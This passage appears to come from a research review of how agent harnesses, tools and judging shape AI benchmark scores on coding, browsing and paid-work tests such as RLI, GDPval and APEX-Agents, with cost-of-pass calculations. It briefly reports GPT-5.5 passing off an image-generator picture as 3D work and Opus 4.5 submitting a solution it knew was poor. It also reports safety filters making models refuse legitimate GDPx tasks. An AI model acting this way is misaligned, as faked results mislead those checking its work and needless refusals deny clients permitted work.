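| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% | 26 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% | 22 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% | 28 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% | 17 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 6 | 4 |

Opus 4.7's 28-point gap is the study's headline result, but the harnesses did not have the same tools. The ReAct harness kept the browser that came with the testing software, while the other two had a web search tool and a text editor. With the same tools in both harnesses, Opus 4.7's gap was only one point. Tools are part of a harness, so the 28 points are still a harness effect, but they may have little to do with planning. Haiku 4.5's 26-point gap is better evidence that the organisation of the work matters, because it is between the two harnesses with identical tools.

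The missing runs also make the size of the gap uncertain. Only 5,907 of the planned 6,255 attempts finished, and all the incomplete sets belong to Claude models. Most of the missing attempts (314) failed with an error code from Anthropic's service for fetching web pages, which the ReAct harness did not use. If these attempts count as wrong answers, Opus 4.7's gap shrinks from 28 points to 14. Leaving them out assumes they would have succeeded as often as the rest, which seems optimistic because questions that require fetching many pages are probably harder and also more likely to trigger the error. The true gap may well be between 14 and 28 points.

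Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. Once he excluded the fault, Claude models followed this pattern on the easier questions, with a gap of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. The pattern disappeared on the harder questions. He had planned to leave reasoning mode on, but he ran every model with it off. A model that can reason at length before acting might gain less from a harness that makes it plan, so the results may not carry over to models as people normally use them.

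### Costs vary more than success rates

*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) analysed results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records both accuracy and cost. The leaderboard typically runs each model in a general-purpose harness and in one designed for the benchmark. In the strongest cases, the specialised harness reached the same accuracy for about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given level of performance normally falls about tenfold per year, so switching harness could save as much as two years of falling prices.

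They also found that harnesses explained more of the variation in performance than models did, after accounting for price and benchmark. This is weaker evidence than a controlled experiment. Most of the specialised harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so the analysis can fit each harness to its own benchmark, but it estimates a single effect for each model across all benchmarks. It therefore understates how much a model matters if that model is excellent at coding but poor at browsing. Holding price constant may also remove some of the advantage of better models, which often cost more.

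Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, found a similar contrast between token use and success in an experiment with two models, three harnesses and 50 command-line tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by no more than 8 points between harnesses. But OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another open-source harness.

That 40-fold difference may be partly an accounting error, because Goose may have reported only part of its token usage. With the model Qwen 3.6 Plus, it reported about 28,000 tokens per solved task, or fewer than 800 per turn. That is barely enough for the instructions and history that a harness normally sends with every model call. Liu and Han calculated costs from their own token records and found smaller differences, from under 10% for some models to three or four times for another.

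Even a threefold difference in cost would matter to the furniture firm if the success rates were the same. It would also be easy to miss, because many leaderboards show only the success rate.

### Do rankings survive a change of harness?

Gundlach and colleagues compared how models ranked in different harnesses on the same benchmark. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the ranking stayed largely the same. On GAIA, two models chosen at random had only a 58% chance of keeping their order, close to the 50% expected by chance. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, the models that did best in one harness tended to do worse in another.

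*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) seems to contradict this. It reports that rankings stay stable under a new harness even when scores are hard to predict. Its data cover eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations, including much of the same leaderboard. Starace cites the paper as evidence that rank order remains stable.

But Ndzomga wanted to know whether a benchmark's operator could save money by running new agents on fewer tasks. He chose the tasks using results from some harnesses, then checked whether agents from another harness ranked in the same order on those tasks as on the full benchmark. With the best method of choosing tasks, about 90% of pairs of agents kept their order. Predictions of the actual scores were much worse, explaining 65% of the variation under a new harness compared with 90% in the easiest test.

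In that test, each agent keeps the same harness and only the number of tasks changes. Suppose model A beats model B in one harness and loses to it in another. A well-chosen half of the benchmark could reproduce both results, and Ndzomga would correctly count the rankings as stable. His finding can help make testing cheaper, but it doesn't imply that a leaderboard made with one harness will rank models correctly for another.

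### One harness, one model and two opposite results

The clearest disagreement is between two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team first tested the model in a standard harness, where it scored 42%. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reports that it scored 78% in Claude Code. Manual corrections to the marking raised the Claude Code score to 95%, but the team rechecked only that agent's answers, so 42% and 78% are the fairer comparison.

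In February 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own, reported no such gain. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that an agent completes about half the time. It compared Claude Code with METR's ReAct harness on Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex with METR's Triframe harness on GPT-5. In Triframe, the model proposes several actions at each step and rates them.

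To see how much the result depended on chance, METR repeatedly resampled its data. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Opus 4.5's token budget in Claude Code to 32 million barely changed its time horizon, so a shortage of tokens probably doesn't explain why Claude Code did no better. METR acknowledges that its connection to the two commercial harnesses was imperfect. It also tested plain GPT-5 instead of the version that OpenAI had adapted for Codex. The experiment makes a very large advantage for the commercial harnesses unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

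The results may differ because the baselines differed in strength. For each model, METR had chosen whichever of its two harnesses did better in preliminary measurements. CORE-Bench's standard harness contained detailed instructions that had helped earlier models, and the leaderboard's team suspects that these may have hindered a more capable one. Replacing a harness that limits a model can produce a large gain even if the new harness is ordinary. Liu and Han cite an extreme example from another study, in which a harness scored 19.1% when the testers had connected it only minimally to the benchmark and 73.4% when they had connected it fully.

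How much the harness matters also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues built a harness in which they could switch off one feature at a time, and tested it with a limited context window. When they switched off summaries of earlier work, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's success rate on long browser tasks fell from 44% to 5%, because the history no longer fitted into the window. On short clinical calculations, which didn't fill the window, removing the summaries made no clear difference.

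Claude Code and Codex are also designed to be used with a person present. In METR's tests the agents worked alone, but GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering to do more if the user wanted. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once followed its plan to the last step, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. A programmer checking on the work could have corrected either mistake, so the commercial harnesses may perform better for customers than they did on METR's tasks.

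### When developers train a model for one harness

A harness may also suit one model better because the developer trained that model in it, as Anthropic trained Claude on certain tool formats. The developer can then adjust the harness to fit how the model behaves. CORE-Bench results provide some evidence of this, since newer Claude models gained more from Claude Code.

| Model | Standard harness | Claude Code | Change (points) |
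|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | about 42% | about −9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |

Opus 4.1 scores higher than its successor, Opus 4.5, in the standard harness but far lower in Claude Code. CORE-Bench has only 45 tasks, so chance could easily explain the smaller changes, but it is unlikely to explain Opus 4.5's gain of about 16 tasks. The pattern is consistent with training for Claude Code, but also with the standard instructions having hampered the 4.5 models.

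Liu and Han cite more direct evidence from a study that gave models additional training on records from one harness. Those models lost as much as 29 points when researchers moved them to another harness, while models without the additional training varied far less.

Yet pairing a model with its own developer's harness doesn't always give the best score. On Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, Opus 5.5 scored only about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks, where the model had more room to improve, it did slightly better in both of the other harnesses. *When Agents Fail* reports an even clearer exception on LOCA-Bench, a test of long-context planning. MiniMax M3, a model from another company, scored 87% in OpenAI's Codex, compared with 76% for OpenAI's own GPT-5.5. In the three other harnesses, MiniMax M3 scored between 13% and 24%.

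A good match between model and harness can greatly improve an agent's score, but who made the harness doesn't reliably predict how good the match will be. Gundlach and colleagues still expect developing the two together to help the largest companies, because outsiders can't afford to train a leading model for their own software, though they admit that their data can't confirm this. The leaderboard's team is considering looking for a suitable harness for each model, having originally assumed that one standard harness would work for all of them.

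### Did the model fail, or did the harness?

A success rate counts a wrong price and a missing quote as the same failure. Two studies from October 2026 separate wrong answers from missing ones.

Wang and colleagues recorded how often each medical agent produced an answer that they could mark. For two of their four kinds of task, they compared harnesses only on the questions that all of them had answered. In eight of ten comparisons, the scores on these shared questions differed by 2 to 6 points, while the share of questions answered differed by up to 54 points. The harness seems to have affected scores mostly by determining whether the agent finished. But questions that every agent answered are probably easier than average, so the harnesses may look more alike than they are.

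Some failures arose only because a particular model was paired with a particular harness. In one version of the harness, the model had to search for a tool and then call it through a second, general-purpose tool. In 95 of 96 attempts at clinical calculations, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found the right tool but tried to call it directly by name, and the harness rejected the request. The model eventually recovered and its score stayed the same, but it used three times as many tokens.

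*When Agents Fail* measures something similar, called the valid completion rate. An attempt counts as valid if the agent stops normally and leaves a result the benchmark can grade, whether or not it is correct. The paper covers four general-purpose harnesses and six benchmarks, with four attempts at each task.

An agent can complete its attempts validly without doing the work. On ClawMark, a benchmark of multi-day office tasks, Kimi K2.7 completed every attempt validly in the Codex harness but scored only 12%. In the DeepAgents harness, it completed 53% of its attempts validly and scored 59%, partly because the benchmark gives credit for work done before a crash.

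The researchers checked the logs for an explanation and found that in some runs, the model wrote in its reasoning what it would do next but then took no action. This affected 7% of attempts in Codex and 41% in a harness called Pi, where Kimi also scored 12%. However, the affected attempts scored almost as well as the others in the same harness, so the missing actions can't explain most of the loss.

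The failure came from the combination of model and harness. Kimi scored 70% on ClawMark in OpenCode, so the model could do much of the work. MiniMax M3 scored 58% in Codex and 63% in Pi, so those harnesses could support it. Evaluators who tested only one model or only one harness would have misidentified the cause.

A harness can also do so much of the work that the choice of model doesn't affect the score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test in which the harness made all the important decisions and seven models submitted identical results. The grading checked only the form of the answer, so a set of invented records scored as high as the correct one. Scores on such a test would not vary between models, however much the models differed in ability.

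## What do benchmarks of paid work measure, and with which tools?

Some benchmarks use tasks that people have paid for, or plausibly would pay for, instead of puzzles and exam questions. They are the closest thing to a public measure of economic potential, but the scores depend on the harness, which work the designers chose, and who decides whether the result is good enough. For example, an agent that can't open a client's design file will fail the job even if the model knows a lot about design.

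Epoch AI reviewed three of these benchmarks in February 2026, and most of this comparison comes from that review.

| | Remote Labor Index | GDPval | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI | OpenAI | Mercor |
| Number of tasks | 240 | 1,320 | 480 |
| Kind of work | Mostly design, video, audio and 3D models | Office work from 44 occupations | Investment banking, consulting, corporate law |
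| Where the tasks come from | Mostly freelancers' past projects | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them |
| Average time for a person | 29 hours | 7 hours | 2 hours |
| Judge | People | People | An AI model with a checklist |
| Web access | Yes | Yes | No |

### Old freelance jobs

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) mostly from finished work they bought from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, for an average of $41 a project. Each project consists of the brief, the files the freelancer started from, and the freelancer's finished product. Of the 240 projects, 207 came from Upwork freelancers, and most of the others were examples the team found online. The work had originally cost an average of $633, with a median of $200. One project, a 3D model of a set of earbuds with five animations of its features, took a person 60 hours.

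Three people compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score, called the automation rate, is the percentage of projects on which most of the judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is likely when nearly all the work is bad. Two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time.

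In more useful checks, Mazeika and colleagues reviewed every piece of work the judges had accepted and looked for wrongly rejected work in a sample of 50 projects. They found none, but a sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best score at the time. The early results are therefore strong evidence that agents failed at nearly everything, but weaker evidence that the best one succeeded on 2.5% of projects rather than, say, 5%.

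The automation rate also isn't the share of freelance work that AI can do, because the team excluded work that requires talking to clients, working in a team or waiting to see results. It also excluded content writing, because AI could already do many of those projects and they would have added little information. Leaving out work that AI does well is a sensible way to build a hard test, but it lowers the score, which is difficult to reconcile with the paper's description of the benchmark as "highly representative" of remote knowledge work.

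Even the successes were mostly on cheap projects. Manus, a commercial agent, had the best score at launch. It automated 2.5% of the projects, but these were worth $1,720 of the $143,991 total, or 1.2%.

### One hour, no Photoshop and a borrowed video model

In 2025 the testers ran Manus and OpenAI's ChatGPT agent as their developers sold them. They ran each of the other models in one of two harnesses. In one, the model controlled a Linux desktop by looking at screenshots and moving the mouse. In the other, it typed commands and could also call separate AI models to make images, speech and video.

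Epoch AI thinks the models could probably do more than they showed with these harnesses. Agents had one hour for projects that took people 29 hours on average, and their computers came with little of the relevant software. Photoshop and the engineering program Fusion 360 don't run on Linux, so agents had to use free alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD. The freelancers whose work they had to match could use any programs they liked.

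In the command-line harness, the instructions strongly encouraged the model to use Google's video generator, Veo 3, whenever a project needed video, so a test of xAI's Grok 4 on such a project was partly a test of Veo, including its trouble with drawing legible text. Mazeika and colleagues describe one failure in which the brief asked for a video of 8 minutes and the result lasted 8 seconds. Veo's clips were about 8 seconds long, so the agent may have submitted a single clip. A better model would have noticed and joined many clips, but Veo would still have had trouble drawing the text.

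It is hard to tell how many failures came from the harness. The judges found that 36% of the work was incomplete, 18% had corrupt or unusable files, and 46% was of poor quality, with some work having more than one of these problems. More time and better software might have prevented many of the incomplete projects and bad files. The budget doesn't seem to have held the agents back, because they spent an average of $2.34 per project, below the $30 limit given in Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*.

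The only direct comparison of harnesses used GPT-5, which scored 1.7% with the command line and 0.8% with the desktop. These scores correspond to four projects and two projects, so the difference could easily be chance, though Mazeika and colleagues took it as a sign that models couldn't yet make full use of a desktop.

Tools can also hide a failure. In July 2026, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was malformed and had no surface textures, but GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture it had made with an image generator. A judge who looked only at the picture would have credited GPT-5.5 with 3D design.

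### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The best automation rate rose more than sixteenfold in just over a year. The project counts below are calculated from the percentages, each of which corresponds to a whole number of projects out of 240.

| Date | Agent | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
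| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which describes a much more generous setup. Claude models ran in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, both with an added tool for controlling a desktop. Models had up to 24 hours per project. The computer had more than 30 professional programs, and a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. A second agent played a demanding client. It opened the files and sent the work back for revision until it accepted the work or the project's budget ran out. The budget was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens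 cost more.

The models and the setup changed together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the July scores. Opus 4.8 completed twice as many projects as Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 worked in a different harness, Claude Cowork. The Center for AI Safety reports that the demanding client improved results, because agents tend to overrate their own work, but it gives no figure for the improvement.

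An earlier upgrade suggests that better conditions do little for a model that can't use them. According to Epoch AI, the testers had already added software and extended the time limit considerably before they tested Claude Opus 4.5, which still completed only nine projects. A stronger model might have gained far more from the same upgrade, because extra time helps only an agent that can see what is wrong with its work.

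The gap between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is easier to interpret. Both ran in July's setup, and Fable's larger budget was meant to offset its higher prices, so most of the 18 extra projects are probably due to the model. Some reports give Fable 5's score as 16.1%, which comes from a test that US export controls interrupted after 218 projects, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet.

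The November scores appear in a comparison table in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which refers readers to a separate document for its methods. If the two latest Fable models ran under the same conditions, the new model accounts for the whole rise from 43 projects to 99. Conditions don't seem to have been much more favorable than in July, since Fable 5.1 completed only five more projects than Fable 5 had. Extra effort is also an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic reports the new model's 41.3% at high effort, while the other models ran at their highest setting. Better models therefore seem to explain most of the rise since July, but the rise before July could have come from either the models or the setup.

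Whether a new score can be compared with these also depends on who judged the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched people's verdicts on older models. Its scores for newer models were far too high (17.9% for GPT-5.5, where people gave 6.3%), though it still ranked the models nearly correctly. An AI judge that can't operate the design software can't open the 3D model behind a picture, so it can't catch a faked one.

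Rerunning one of the 2025 models in the 2026 setup would be the best way to separate the effect of better tools from the effect of better models. If GPT-5 still completed about four projects, that would suggest the better tools help only a better model.

### GDPval: a day's work in an office

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. The benchmark covers 44 occupations in which people do much of their work on a computer, drawn from the nine industries that contribute most to US gross domestic product (GDP). Experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation. In one task, like the furniture firm's agent, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a spreadsheet of prices, but must also look up the relevant World Health Organization standards.

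In GDPval, experts compare the AI's file with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of comparisons when the benchmark launched. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties). Epoch AI considered GDPval the closest of the three benchmarks to saturation at that point.

The models tested in GDPval didn't all have the same tools. OpenAI's models had web search and a code interpreter with suitable libraries, roughly what ChatGPT offers, while Claude models worked through Anthropic's website. Office workers would use the models in similar ways, but a gap between an OpenAI model and a Claude model could come from either the models or the products. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, GDPval-AA, with the same harness for every model. Its AI judge compares models only with each other, so the scores don't measure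 how close any model is to a professional.

Web search also becomes more of a problem over time, because a model tested later can look up what happened after the date when a task is set. About 5% of the tasks are set at a date that has already passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if it were still to come.

In the GDPval paper, OpenAI also tested how much a better harness would help GPT-5 (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave it longer instructions to check its work thoroughly, in particular by turning its files into images and looking at them. They also let it download material from the web and make four attempts, and had another copy of GPT-5 choose the best. With the new instructions, the agent looked at its own files in 97% of runs, up from 15%. Stray black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, disappeared.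 Serious formatting errors in slides fell from 86% to 64%, and the instructions led experts to prefer its work five percentage points more often.

GPT-5 could already read images, so the instructions mainly got it to use that ability. But the agent still left serious errors in most of its presentations, even though it looked at nearly all of its files. Either it didn't notice the errors or it couldn't fix them.

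### Do 79 tools hold a model back?

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help train and test AI. To build it, teams of former bankers, consultants and lawyers spent 5 to 10 days acting out a project for an imaginary client, sending emails, building spreadsheets and writing reports. Each project left behind a "world" of about 166 files, and the experts then wrote tasks that an agent could do only by finding the right files among them. Other experts attempted 96 of the tasks and took an average of 1.37 hours, less than the 1.70 hours the task writers had estimated.

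An AI model, Gemini 3 Flash, marks each result against a checklist with an average of four items, and the agent must satisfy every item to pass. Its marks were correct on 98.5% of 747 items that experts had also marked. Gemini 3 Flash also had the highest score in January 2026, at 24.0%. In the sample of its own work, it wrongly accepted only one of 84 items, so there is little sign that it favored itself.

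Each agent attempted every task eight times. Gemini 3 Flash passed 36.7% of the tasks at least once and 13.4% every time. If each attempt had an independent 24% chance of success, it would have passed about 89% at least once. Its failures were therefore concentrated in the same tasks, where more attempts would not have helped much.

In the original harness, an agent started with only a few tools, including some for finding others, and had to add any other tool to a "toolbelt" before using it. Epoch AI counts 79 tools, while Vidgen and colleagues count 63 in a standard world. Epoch AI suspects that this setup held models back. Many of the tools are thin wrappers around well-known Python libraries for editing documents and slides, so a model that can already use the library has to learn the wrapper's syntax instead. Epoch AI expected a harness built around writing code, such as Claude Code,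 to do better.

Vidgen and colleagues report that agents made about 1.3 million tool calls in total. More than a fifth of these calls (278,000) only added tools to the toolbelt or inspected them. These figures don't show that agents would have passed more tasks without this overhead.

Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing the suspicion in *Is Bash All You Need?*, where they ran all 480 tasks with different sets of tools. A "shell" here is a command line on which the agent can run its own programs. The scores are the average share of checklist items the agent satisfied.

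| Tools available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Tokens per task, Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 specialised tools | 41.1% | 39.8% | 397,000 |
| Shell and specialised tools | 47.2% | 45.5% | 396,000 |
| Shell only | 48.5% | 44.6% | 215,000 |

Opus 4.8 scored 7.4 points higher with only the shell than with only the specialised tools, and GPT-5.5 scored 4.8 points higher. But agents in Mercor's harness could already run code, so the middle row is closest to their setup. Removing the specialised tools from that setup raised one model's score by 1.3 points and lowered the other's by 0.9, neither a detectable change, but it nearly halved Opus 4.8's token use.

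So Epoch AI seems right that the specialised tools add little for a model that can write code, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that they lower its score. Mak and colleagues used 20 tools and no toolbelt, so 79 tools that the agent has to manage could still do more harm. The first row, where the same models do clearly worse, also matters to a company that can't let an agent run arbitrary code.

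By autumn 2026, the top score on Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* was 75.5%, from Claude Sonnet 5.5. The rise from 24.0% in January does not show that success tripled, because in September Mercor changed the task specifications, the tools and the worlds, and stopped rewarding noncommittal answers (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*). Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* now limits agents to 100 turns, compared with 250 steps before, and warns that results at other settings may not be comparable.

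The score's meaning may also have changed. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* describes the share of tasks passed on one attempt as a companion to the leaderboard's primary measure. If the primary measure is the average share of checklist items satisfied, 75.5% should be compared with Gemini 3 Flash's January score of 39.5%. The same agent can score very differently on the two measures. With only a shell, Opus 4.8 satisfied 48.5% of the checklist items in Mak and colleagues' tests and passed 30.0% of the tasks.

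Training on similar tasks may also have helped. Mercor (2026) reports training a model on 1,928 tasks from a companion dataset, and the company licenses datasets of this kind. If so, by Chollet's argument, the score is weaker evidence of general ability, though no less useful to a customer who wants this kind of work done.

### Which work should count?

GDPval starts from the economy as a whole and covers many kinds of work, but it gives every occupation 30 tasks regardless of size, so a small occupation counts as much as a large one. The official categories that describe occupations can also be too vague to sample from. Mazeika and colleagues rejected these categories for RLI because they include activities such as retrieving information from electronic sources, which nearly every office job involves.

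RLI takes its tasks from real freelance projects, each with a client and a price, rather than inventing them for a test. Epoch AI thinks this makes its tasks the most realistic of the three benchmarks. But the sample leaves out the large amount of valuable work that is never sold on freelance marketplaces. It also includes only work that a judge can inspect in a web browser, which is why so much of it is video and 3D design.

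In November 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis proposed a third approach with its benchmark *GDPx*. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come from a few fields that can use the strongest models profitably, and they consider it a mistake to sample by share of GDP. The benchmark has 206 tasks from 14 specialist companies in 11 fields, including chip design, cybersecurity, biology, quantitative trading and AI research itself. They deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance.

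This makes sense for tracking the strongest models. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. But a cheap model that writes millions of ordinary quotes could also be worth a lot, and GDPx would not measure that. A high score in chip design would show only that a model is good at chip design. The benchmark's underlying prediction, that most of the money is there, needs separate evidence.

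Artificial Analysis has moved away from GDPval. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists AA-Briefcase, another of its tests, among the knowledge-work components of its overall index, and lists GDPval-AA among the additional tests outside the index. Anthropic reports two results for AA-Briefcase, a checklist score and an Elo rating from head-to-head comparisons.

| Model | RLI | AA-Briefcase, checklist | AA-Briefcase, Elo |
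|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 66.1% | 1785 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 61.2% | 1800 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 61.5% | 1669 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 52.0% | 1569 |

Fable 5.2 completes almost twice as many RLI projects as Opus 5.5, but on AA-Briefcase it leads by only five points on the checklist and is slightly behind on Elo. A firm that commissions animations and a firm that commissions reports could therefore reasonably choose different models. Results also depend on how the work is judged. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 are level on the checklist, but on the usual Elo scale their gap implies that judges would prefer Opus's work about 68% of the time, so the checklist evidently misses something that decides which work judges prefer in direct comparisons.

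Designers also choose how hard their benchmark will be, so the level of a score means almost nothing by itself. At GDPx's launch, the best model scored 12%, and nearly every model scored zero on its finance and legal tasks. At about the same time, agents were scoring around 75% on APEX-Agents, which consists of banking, consulting and law tasks. Kan and colleagues wanted GDPx to have tasks that the best models would usually fail. APEX-Agents had taken a similar approach a year earlier against much weaker models, collecting answers from the leading agents of the time while its tasks were being written.

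Some models refuse part of the work in GDPx. Kan and colleagues report that safety filters lowered the overall scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and they publish a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment. The second ranking is a better guide to the models' ability, though the first is more useful to a biology company that can't get the filters lifted. By late November, GPT-6.2 Astra had taken the lead.

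### Why completing the tasks is not doing the job

In all three older benchmarks, the agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result, whereas people at work ask what the client meant, show a draft and change their approach. GDPval and RLI also supply exactly the information that the task requires, so the agent doesn't have to decide what is relevant. APEX-Agents leaves more of that to the agent by mixing the right files with duplicates and unrelated projects, but the question is still complete.

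Before writing Mercor's APEX-Agents benchmark, Vidgen and colleagues surveyed 227 bankers, consultants and lawyers, who spent only 47% of their working time on the core activities of their profession. Meetings took 14%, communication 14%, and administration 11%. The benchmark draws its tasks from the core activities, so even an agent that did them all perfectly would cover less than half of these people's working time, though it might make some of the meetings unnecessary.

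A benchmark can also miss part of the job within a task it tests. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work from a company that sells training data, describes a client called Anna who wants to know whether to sell her flat in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of profit, but didn't mention that she would lose it if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. A checklist based on Anna's question would give the agent full marks because she hadn't asked about a deadline, but an accountant should have warned her about it.

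Mazeika and colleagues make a bolder claim for RLI. They argue that an AI that could automate all current remote work, without having trained narrowly for it, would probably have skills general enough to learn new jobs too. That may be true, but they acknowledge that RLI excludes work with clients and in teams. An AI could therefore complete all 240 projects and still do worse than people at much of what remote workers do.

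Epoch AI has also tried the models on its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard it expects of an employee. One research organisation's work is a small sample, but these were tasks its staff needed done, and nobody had adapted them for a benchmark.

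The benchmarks can still help predict changes at work. Epoch AI expects higher scores to go with greater usefulness, mainly for people who hand isolated tasks to an AI. It compares the likely effect to that of coding agents on programming, where people spend less time doing the work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

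## Does success on work tasks show that an AI system is worth its cost?

When an agent passes a task on a benchmark of paid work, a judge has accepted one file. A firm that wants to make money from the agent has to pay for every attempt, including the failures. It also has to check the results, repair the bad ones, and fit the agent into the way it works, and any of these can cost more than the model does. Customers also have to want what the agent produces.

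### What one good result costs

Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, define the expected cost of getting one correct answer as

v = C / R

where C is the average cost of an attempt and R is the probability that it succeeds. If attempts are independent, it takes 1/R of them on average to get a success. An agent that never succeeds has an infinite cost-of-pass. The paper calls the thing being priced a "model" but defines it as the whole pipeline that produces the answer, so a change of harness can change both C and R.

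Erol and colleagues also treat hiring a human expert as an option, and use whichever is cheaper for each problem, a model or the expert. They tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and the best choice varied with the task. On two-digit addition, OpenAI's o1 cost about 400 times as much per correct answer as the small model Llama-3.1-8B. On problems from AIME, a hard school mathematics competition, a buyer who could use either Llama or a human expert would have paid an average of $15.33 per problem. With OpenAI's o3-mini in place of Llama, the average would have been $2.03.

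On a benchmark the answers are already known, so checking them costs almost nothing. Suppose the furniture firm also draws up proposals for whole offices, each with a floor plan and a price. A designer's time for one proposal costs $60. An agent costs $4 per attempt, and a designer needs $30 worth of time to check the result. If half of the attempts are good, the cost-of-pass is only $8, which looks like a bargain. But the designer has to check the bad attempts too, so a good proposal really costs

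($4 + $30) / 0.5 = $68

and the firm would do better to leave the work to the designer. At 80% success, the cost is $34 / 0.8 = $42.50, and the firm saves $17.50 per proposal.

The agent saves money when it succeeds more than 57% of the time ($34 divided by $60). The price of the model matters little here. Even a free model that succeeded half the time would only match the designer's cost, because two checks cost $60. Halving the cost of checking would reduce the $68 to $38. The firm might therefore gain more from making proposals easier to check than from using a cheaper model, for example with a tool that shows each price next to its row in the price list.

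Both calculations assume that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which often isn't true. On APEX-Agents, Gemini 3 Flash's failures were concentrated in the same tasks. If the agent always gets four kinds of proposal right and always gets the fifth wrong, its success rate is 80%, but retrying the fifth kind never works. The firm should give up after one failure and pay the designer, which brings the average cost to $46.

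Checks can also miss errors. Suppose the designer accepts one in ten of the bad proposals, and each one costs the firm $1,000 to fix. At 80% success, about 2.4% of the accepted proposals would be bad. That would raise the average cost by $24, to about $66, and eliminate the saving. But designers also make mistakes in their own proposals, and the firm would need to know how often before rejecting the agent.

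### Review and rework in GDPval

OpenAI made a calculation of this kind for its benchmark of office work. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) consider an expert who asks a model for a result, reviews it and asks again if it isn't good enough. If no attempt is satisfactory, the expert does the whole task unaided. They also consider using the output directly, and trying the model only once. They found that models could save experts time and money in these scenarios.

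Applied to the office proposals, the different arrangements give these average costs, assuming independent attempts:

| Arrangement | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Use the first result unchecked | $4 | $4 |
| Try once, then pay the designer | $64 | $46 |
| Try up to twice, then pay the designer | $66 | $43.20 |
| Keep trying until one is good | $68 | $42.50 |
| Designer only | $60 | $60 |

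The cost in the first row is low because the firm sends its customers every bad proposal. In the other rows, more attempts help at 80% and hurt at 50%. If the first try isn't worth its cost, a second try with the same odds isn't either.

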